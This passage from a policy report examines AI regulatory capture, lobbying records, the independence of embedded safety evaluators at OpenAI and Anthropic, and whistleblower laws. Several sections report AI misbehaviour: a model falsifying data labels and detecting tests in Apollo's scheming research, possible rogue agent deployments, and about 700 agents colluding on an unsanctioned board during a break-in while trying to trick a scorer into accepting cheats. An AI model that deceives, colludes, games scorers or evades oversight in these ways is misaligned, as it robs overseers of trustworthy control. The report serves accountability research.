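The review's list of contributors is a small example of influence disclosure. It shows that one contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias, but readers can take them into account. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose similar ties with the officials who receive their reports.

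### Records of contacts with officials

American lobbying reports name a company's lobbyists, the agencies they contacted, the subjects they raised and how much the company spent. They rarely show what the company asked for. In the executive branch, the law covers contacts with White House staff, senior officials and political appointees, but not with most career staff, so an engineer who persuades a government scientist to adopt a test usually has not made a lobbying contact. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt.

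The Freedom of Information Act reaches further, because anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. But agencies can withhold classified material, such as details of the government's cyber benchmark, and confidential business information. Courts used to ask in most cases whether releasing business information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019. Now the information qualifies as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that has never published a test can easily meet the first condition.

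Agencies can withhold internal deliberations for up to 25 years. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply this exemption to papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department to support their own claims to water. By the same reasoning, emails that a developer sends an agency to promote its own interests should not count as internal. But lower courts have protected advice from outside consultants, so an agency might try to withhold the emails by describing the developer as a technical adviser.

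The Act covers the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios directs, but not Congress or the president's immediate staff. As the White House becomes more involved in running CAISSI, whether the public can obtain a message may depend on which office kept it.

Officials who want collective advice from outsiders may have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It requires balanced membership, advance notice of meetings and, with some exceptions, public access to meetings and papers. Officials can avoid these duties by asking each participant for an individual opinion. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Even if industry lobbyists had attended its meetings, the court reasoned, they had no vote or veto. The White House could use similar arguments to defend its closed meeting with AI companies in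 August 2026.

Comment dockets are easy to search, but an agency opens one only when it proposes a rule or asks for public views. The White House office that reviews draft regulations also publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders. CAISI's tests are not regulations, so it can usually change a test without creating a docket or an entry on that list.

The EU has a lobbying register, and since 2025 Commission managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, along with minutes. Previously, the meeting rules covered only commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments. The rules still don't cover technical staff below management level, even though these staff may choose the tests for AI models.

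EU citizens and residents can also request documents that the Commission, Council or Parliament wrote or received. These bodies may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, an investigation or a decision that disclosure would seriously undermine. They must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, unless they refused in order to protect public security.

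Because CEN and CENELEC are private, the EU's access rules do not apply to them directly. The public can request only the papers that the two bodies have given to an EU institution, and the Commission has no record of who employs JTC 21's experts.

Informal contacts can leave gaps even in public files, and a right to documents is of little use if officials do not keep them. In 2025 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not produce text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer about vaccine purchases.

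### Following a developer's test into government

Suppose a developer offers a government agency a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The agency adopts the test and uses it on the developer's next model, and a standards committee then copies it. An outsider would need a different document to reconstruct each step.

| Step | Document that would record it | Could an outsider get it in the US? | Could an outsider get it in the EU? |
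|---|---|---|---|
| Developer designs the test | Design notes and early results | No, unless the agency has a copy | No, unless an EU institution has a copy |
| Developer offers it to the agency | Emails, slides and meeting notes | Partly; the agency may remove confidential details | Partly; minutes are more likely if a manager attended |
| Agency compares it with other tests | Internal memo and trial results | Usually not, if the memo contains advice given before the decision | Possibly, unless release would seriously undermine the decision |
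| Agency adopts it | Final method or instructions to staff | Yes if published; no if classified | Yes if published; otherwise only on request |
| Agency tests the new model | Full results | Perhaps a summary | Perhaps a summary |
| Standards committee copies it | Drafts, comments and minutes | Usually not, if the committee is private | Only papers that reached an EU institution |

The emails most likely to become public would show that the developer supplied the test, but it may have done so out of honest expertise. Design notes could show whether its engineers knew about a weakness and left it out of the test. The agency's memo could show whether staff had checked the test and considered others. The notes and the memo would best distinguish expertise from capture, but outsiders are least likely to see them.

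A narrow request can still produce useful evidence. An outsider could ask for the dates of meetings, the names of tests the agency considered and the first version of each file it received. If the agency searches properly and finds no comparison with another test, it probably never made one in writing. That would cast doubt on a claim that the agency weighed the alternatives carefully, though it would not prove that the developer influenced the choice of test.

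Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring any agency that adopts a test to publish who designed it, who paid for it and which alternatives staff tried. The test questions could stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. For outsiders to benefit, CAISSI would need to publish at least this much, but it has stopped publishing its safety reports.

### The OpenAI papers in Brussels

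Freedom of information requests have exposed one company's attempt to influence AI rules. In June 2023, TIME published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents it had obtained from the European Commission through such requests. The documents included a record of a June 2022 meeting between OpenAI and Commission officials, and a seven-page paper that the company sent to the Commission and Council in September 2022.

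OpenAI argued that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The company said other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI, would be enough. When Perrigo published the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for AI regulation.

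The version the European Parliament approved that month did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put a smaller set of duties on the companies that made the underlying models. The documents show what the company requested and when, and the later text included much of what it wanted.

The disclosed documents do not show that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had also pressed for looser duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and Council, but it was Parliament that approved the text. Lawmakers could also have accepted the argument on its merits, because the danger from a general-purpose system depends partly on how people use it. To test that explanation, an investigator would need Parliament's drafting notes and records of its members' meetings with all three companies.

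The disclosure came almost six months before negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so they had time to consider what OpenAI had asked for. The final law still did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it put extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones.

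## Whether outside audits of developers are independent

Most of what a developer discloses describes its own work. An outside audit can produce evidence that the developer did not select, if the auditor can choose what to examine and publish what it finds. But developers generally choose their own auditors, except for any experts the EU's AI Office may appoint. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contrasts this with aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot certify their own products, and proposes a federal body to assign auditors.

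Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Scheming research*, its list of findings on whether models deceive their developers. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI model, but in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it suspected a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

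Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to start earlier through embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and people.

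Anthropic pledged in September to let such evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him offering "employee-like access". Anthropic let in a team from METR in October, and OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

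| Developer | Assessor | What it examines | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two planned assessments, the first limited to that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
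| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | What happens inside models during training | A group of embedded researchers |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Six people |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consultancy | Model behaviour and safeguards | At least $1 billion from each company over five years |

### Who picks the auditor and the question

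A developer that chooses its own auditor could choose an undemanding one, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly picked organisations with a record of criticising developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considered all four of OpenAI's choices good. A review that METR (2026) published in May found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey of model use that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

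A developer can also control which individuals assess it. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest concerns, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A company has good reason to check anyone who will handle its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher who had embarrassed it. Outsiders would probably learn of this only if Transluce told them.

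The scope of an audit matters as much as who conducts it. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that the audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An employer could pass the audit without anyone examining the most harmful practices.

OpenAI's pilot concentrates on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use. This is a sensible start after the July incidents, though it leaves out much of what worries governments, such as whether a finished model could help someone build a biological weapon. Within that scope, METR is free to set its own priorities and design its own searches, and it will try to provoke misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The choice of training run is also reassuring, because OpenAI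 offered its largest run when it could have offered a small one that it already knew was clean.

Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find it false. But a developer may face important risks that its claims do not cover, and an assessor working through a fixed list has less time to look for them.

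### Access to systems and staff

In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI promises assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Each assessor gets what OpenAI agrees its evaluation needs. Transluce, for example, will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It can also read selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. It can request more access during its evaluation, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

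The assessors' access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo described its own as limited in scope. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

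Von Arx's point about Slack is strong because staff often argue about a test in messages long before anyone writes a formal document, and an assessor who cannot search those messages has to know in advance which document to request. The list of approved employees also discourages staff who disagree with their managers, the people an assessor most needs to meet. They may be especially cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute involving contact with METR.

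OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Some caution is reasonable in a first trial with four outside organisations, and assessors learn more from even limited access than from three days with a nearly finished model. But OpenAI could have run a pilot without banning assessors from reading Slack, and Altman's promise included no such exception. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

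OpenAI also controls how Apollo uses what employees say. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored repeated alarms from a monitoring system. Apollo could publish this if it found records of the alarms and no record of a response, or if OpenAI confirmed the account. Otherwise, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

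The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and an auditor should in any case look for documents to support what people say. Its drawback is greatest when the company kept no record, because the engineer's memory may then be the only evidence. Journalists and investigators often handle such cases by publishing the claim alongside the company's denial, whereas Apollo's terms would leave readers with an unexplained refusal.

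Anthropic's terms allow more access. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR's team employee-like access. It had earlier described embedded evaluators as able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. For an assessment published in November, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other unpublished data.

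### Who pays

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR also says it takes no money from frontier developers. Refusing fees removes the most familiar danger in auditing, that an auditor will soften a report to keep a paying client. The assessor still depends on the developer, however, because nobody can run thousands of tests on a closed model without computing power the developer supplies.

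Goodfire is harder to classify as independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a better offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

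Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISSI's annual budget. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment.

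Accenture would be committing a large sum to work that depends on developers giving it access, though the plan does not amount to a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to its auditor. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Its experience with those customers could help it find faults that a research nonprofit would miss, but could also make it reluctant to publish a finding that frightened them. Accenture will be the hardest test of the criteria Anthropic published in October, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

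Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators helps only if they can publish conflicting views. If a biologist at SecureBio disagreed with an Accenture team about how dangerous a model was, the public would need to see both opinions to know that the question was unsettled.

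### What readers get to see

Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Reports of a company "veto" over embedded assessments therefore overstate the developers' power. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to describe its own conditions and limits. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and monitoring.

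Transluce also controls the text of its report, except that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are likely to include OpenAI's most capable models, which were the ones involved in the summer's worst incidents. The public will therefore read only about released models, while the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

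METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can keep out of an audit report even when it cannot block the report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic has no power to block METR's reports. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

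Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research would help its competitors, and if they then moved faster too, publication could add to the danger. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. They can at least tell that METR did not simply repeat the company's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

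METR also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it made the estimate seem further below two than it was. No disclosure law would have exposed this without someone outside the company reading both versions.

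Once an assessor publishes its findings, the developer largely decides how to respond. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and the board's committee, or go to the committee directly. This lets an assessor bypass a manager who wants to bury a problem. However, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the terms Transluce has published do not commit OpenAI to fix the problems Transluce finds. Outsiders could learn whether OpenAI had repaired a weak test only if OpenAI or a later assessor reported on it.

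### The Forum's conditions and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, tried to set common terms before most of these agreements existed. Its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It asks for five things:

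1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not pay them according to their findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions last for a limited time and protect only critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
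4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's pilot meets the second condition well and the third in part. It provides the route to the board committee that the Forum wanted, but Transluce's agreement allows redaction of any "non-public information", a much wider category than critical interests. Anthropic had an equally wide right to redact METR's report. OpenAI fails most clearly on the fifth condition, which Anthropic comes closer to meeting. Accenture could fall short of the first condition if it did substantial business installing Anthropic's models for clients.

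Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted access that it said was not like an employee's. Apollo had also called for employee-equivalent access in September and settled for less in November. Both may have reasonably decided that limited access was better than none. But their concessions show that OpenAI has the stronger bargaining position, because it can run its models without assessors, who need its cooperation to examine them.

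The Forum has also written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators. One condition is that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another requires clear disclosure of potential conflicts of interest. METR has used the standard in a public report, Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and the Forum lists SecureBio as an early adopter. A SecureBio report that followed the standard would let readers judge whether Anthropic had such control over SecureBio.

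A checklist can let readers see and compare weak terms, though it cannot give an evaluator access that the developer refuses. A reader could compare Transluce's answers with METR's to see which developer had imposed tighter limits. This works only if the checklist includes the right questions.

### Job offers, donors and the next invitation

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks a checklist meant to establish that AI evaluators are independent does not do so. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that it asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Rules in other fields also cover past ties. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

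The standard's general rule on potential conflicts is broader than the checklist question on simultaneous employment, and an evaluator who followed the rule conscientiously would disclose a job offer. METR disclosed that an evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's report for this. METR correctly answered no to the checklist question, so anyone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

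In another case, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits Cunningham's recent employment. Bak-Coleman does not show that either person altered a finding. Still, the loophole exists, and the Forum could close it by asking about the past four years and about any job under discussion. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waits between working for one side and joining the other. Such a wait would do more than disclosure if it were long enough to make a job offer less tempting.

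Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars evaluators controlled by the company under evaluation but not those controlled by its competitors. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. A competitor's investment would give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI, which is the opposite of capture by the company it assesses but just as damaging to trust. Two American heart associations let experts with such ties join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

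Bak-Coleman raises a broader objection to donors in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by the most cost-effective means, and from those charities to evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if BP and Shell backed a charity that funded oil company inspectors. AEF-1's ban on developer control would not cover this arrangement, because a shareholder's charity is separate from the company.

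METR's refusal of developers' money therefore addresses only part of the criticism. METR also checks for conflicts by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. An outsider could well lose some trust on learning that a major donor owned shares in the company being assessed. But METR makes this judgement about itself, and it cannot easily know how an outsider would react to details it decides not to publish.

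The direction of any bias is also less clear than the comparison with oil suggests. Charities that fund AI safety work often do so because they believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator hoping to please them might exaggerate a danger. A donor who owns shares might prefer that the evaluator understate it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic shortly before the company's stock market listing, when bad news could have been especially costly to shareholders, and still reported a plausible breach of the warning threshold. An evaluator protecting its donors' investments would be unlikely to do that, although this does not prove that money never influences METR.

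Companies and safety officials defend such ties by pointing to the small pool of specialists, and a strict four-year ban would exclude much of the available expertise. But telling readers about the ties would not reduce that expertise. An evaluator negotiating for a job could also contribute technical work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

Auditors' need for future access may influence them more than jobs or donations do, and METR itself has provided evidence of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

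METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the work. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the release of its private information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out claims it could not defend is ordinary good practice, but allowing companies to withdraw secretly is more serious, because a company with alarming results could have left and readers would have seen a reassuring report about those that stayed.

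AEF-1 can do little about evaluators' dependence on developers for future access, since no disclosure can guarantee that a developer will invite an evaluator back. For example, Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and Transluce hopes to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI. It may therefore be negotiating for better access while it writes its first report. Anthropic's decision to admit METR after a critical review suggests that an evaluator can be honest without losing access, at least when the company wants credibility. A company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

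### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then let METR examine the break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of the report. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says they took no payment.

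The investigators learned much that outsiders could not have. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and some 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how OpenAI's test scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the contractor's own summary, describes efforts over several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. These findings are much more alarming than one faulty agent leaving its test, and they give regulators something specific to look for in other companies' models.

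OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and the inquiry concentrated on that week, so METR could say little about whether the same behaviour was common at other times. METR also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Shutting down a dangerous model is a responsible precaution, but it also prevented METR from repeating the events under different conditions, which would have been the most direct way to find their cause.

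The team also had little time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. Three people working for six days had at most 18 working days between them, so to read all 70,000 messages, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day before looking at any other record. The team relied heavily on AI to analyse the material, and OpenAI paid for the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000. Most of the analysis was done by a model that had played a minor part in the incident.

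In at least one case, this AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR caught the problem and found no specific evidence that the model had deliberately played the conduct down. Spoofing in 7% of the transcripts that METR examined also made the logs less reliable. Better contractual terms would have removed the limits that OpenAI placed on the investigators, but not the difficulty of reconstructing what hundreds of agents had done.

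OpenAI could also redact material, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report noted otherwise. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did that week and why. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, and it cannot settle whether the company's managers should have foreseen the danger.

### Audits stop at the developer

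METR's inquiry did not examine whether any regulator had overlooked a warning, and an agreement with OpenAI could not have given METR access to a regulator's files. The same is true of every embedded assessment in late 2026. A developer can give an assessor access to its servers and staff, but it cannot authorise the assessor to read CAISSI's internal memos, question the AI Office or find out who proposed a sentence in a European standard.

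An audit can still provide indirect evidence about a regulator. Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's deception tests misses a common form of deception, and a government institute has adopted the same test. The finding would show that the institute's results were also unreliable, and it could break the recursive loop because Transluce chose its own methods. But it would not show whether the institute had checked the test before adopting it, or whether OpenAI had pressed the institute to adopt it. If the weakness appeared only in an internal model, Transluce could not publish the result, and the institute might never hear of it.

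Audits can strengthen a captured standard. Confirming that a developer met an official threshold does not show that the threshold is sensible, but officials may cite the result as proof that their system works. METR's prominence adds another risk. It has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, led the Hugging Face inquiry and reported on four companies together. If its methods missed a kind of problem, several audits that appear separate would all miss it.

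An outside auditor would need a mandate from a legislature or court to ask why a regulator accepted a particular test. The people most likely to know already work for the agency or the developer.

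## Whistleblower protection and its limits

An employee who watched a developer steer a regulator towards a weak test could explain things an auditor would never find in the files. But speaking up can be expensive. OpenAI initially made Daniel Kokotajlo's shares, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. He spoke out anyway, as Gantt recounts in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

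In June 2024, current and former AI company employees signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks. In a passage quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute, they complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, credits the case with influencing several bills, including California's SB 53 and a federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

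### Five parts of a protection law

A whistleblower law has to specify whom it protects, what they may report, how sure they must be, who may receive the report, and what happens if the employer retaliates. A person generally has to meet all the conditions to be protected, so someone with solid evidence of a serious danger can still lose protection by giving it to the wrong recipient.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive, as it covers the AI Act | US: proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
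|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors |
| What | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of the Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses |
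| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, Congress, managers |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

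California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 extended protection to reports of dangers that may be legal, but only for "covered employees". The definition of that term, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading is correct, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

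The danger must also reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths might have no right to warn the government. The law excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage they do. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger to even one person.

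SB 53 does more for employees who report concerns inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore be identified and fired without having a claim under SB 53.

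The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee must show that protected reporting contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees.

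Even a successful report may not lead to action, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, as LawAI notes. The California Legislature's bill text exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The statute on Counsel Stack requires the attorney general to publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but only with anonymised, aggregated information.

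The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people and more conduct. It protects reports of acts that are lawful on their face but defeat the object or purpose of a rule. This might include a developer obeying the letter of the AI Act while offering the AI Office a test it knew to be useless, though a court would have to decide how broadly the phrase applies. The directive also bars employers from using confidentiality agreements to punish workers for protected reports.

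The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, about eight months before the directive's protection covered breaches of the AI Act. People can send encrypted, anonymous messages and receive replies. Those who report to the office get the same protection as those who report to a national authority. People who go to the press are protected only in certain cases, such as when official channels have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

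This protection depends on national employment law, so it helps an engineer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco. The engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel, but if the company retaliated, an American court would probably hear the case. SB 53's list of recipients includes federal authorities and the state attorney general, but no foreign regulator.

The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with sponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, in every state. It would not require an employee to predict 50 deaths, and would instead cover reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

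### Contractors, evaluators, committee members and government testers

Many of the people best placed to notice capture do not work for a developer. The three measures treat them very differently.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor at a developer | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party evaluator | No | Probably, if the evaluator works for the developer under contract | Perhaps, if the evaluator counts as a contractor |
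| Standards-committee member | Only a developer's covered employee | Possibly, if the report concerns a breach of EU law | Only through a job or contract with a company the bill covers |
| Government tester | No; federal staff have a separate law | National officials, yes; Commission staff mainly have separate rules | Federal staff already have a separate law |
| Capture that breaks no law | Only if the developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger | Only if it defeats the purpose of a rule | Only if a company ignores a substantial and specific danger |

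SB 53's exclusion of contractors matters because frontier developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. California's older law protects an evaluator's employee if the evaluator retaliates over a report of lawbreaking. But an evaluator has most reason to fear retaliation from the developer, which can decline to hire it again. The EU directive covers the cancellation of contracts and blacklisting, and also protects organisations connected with the person who reported. Even so, an evaluator would struggle to show that a developer had refused a new contract in retaliation rather than because it preferred another evaluator.

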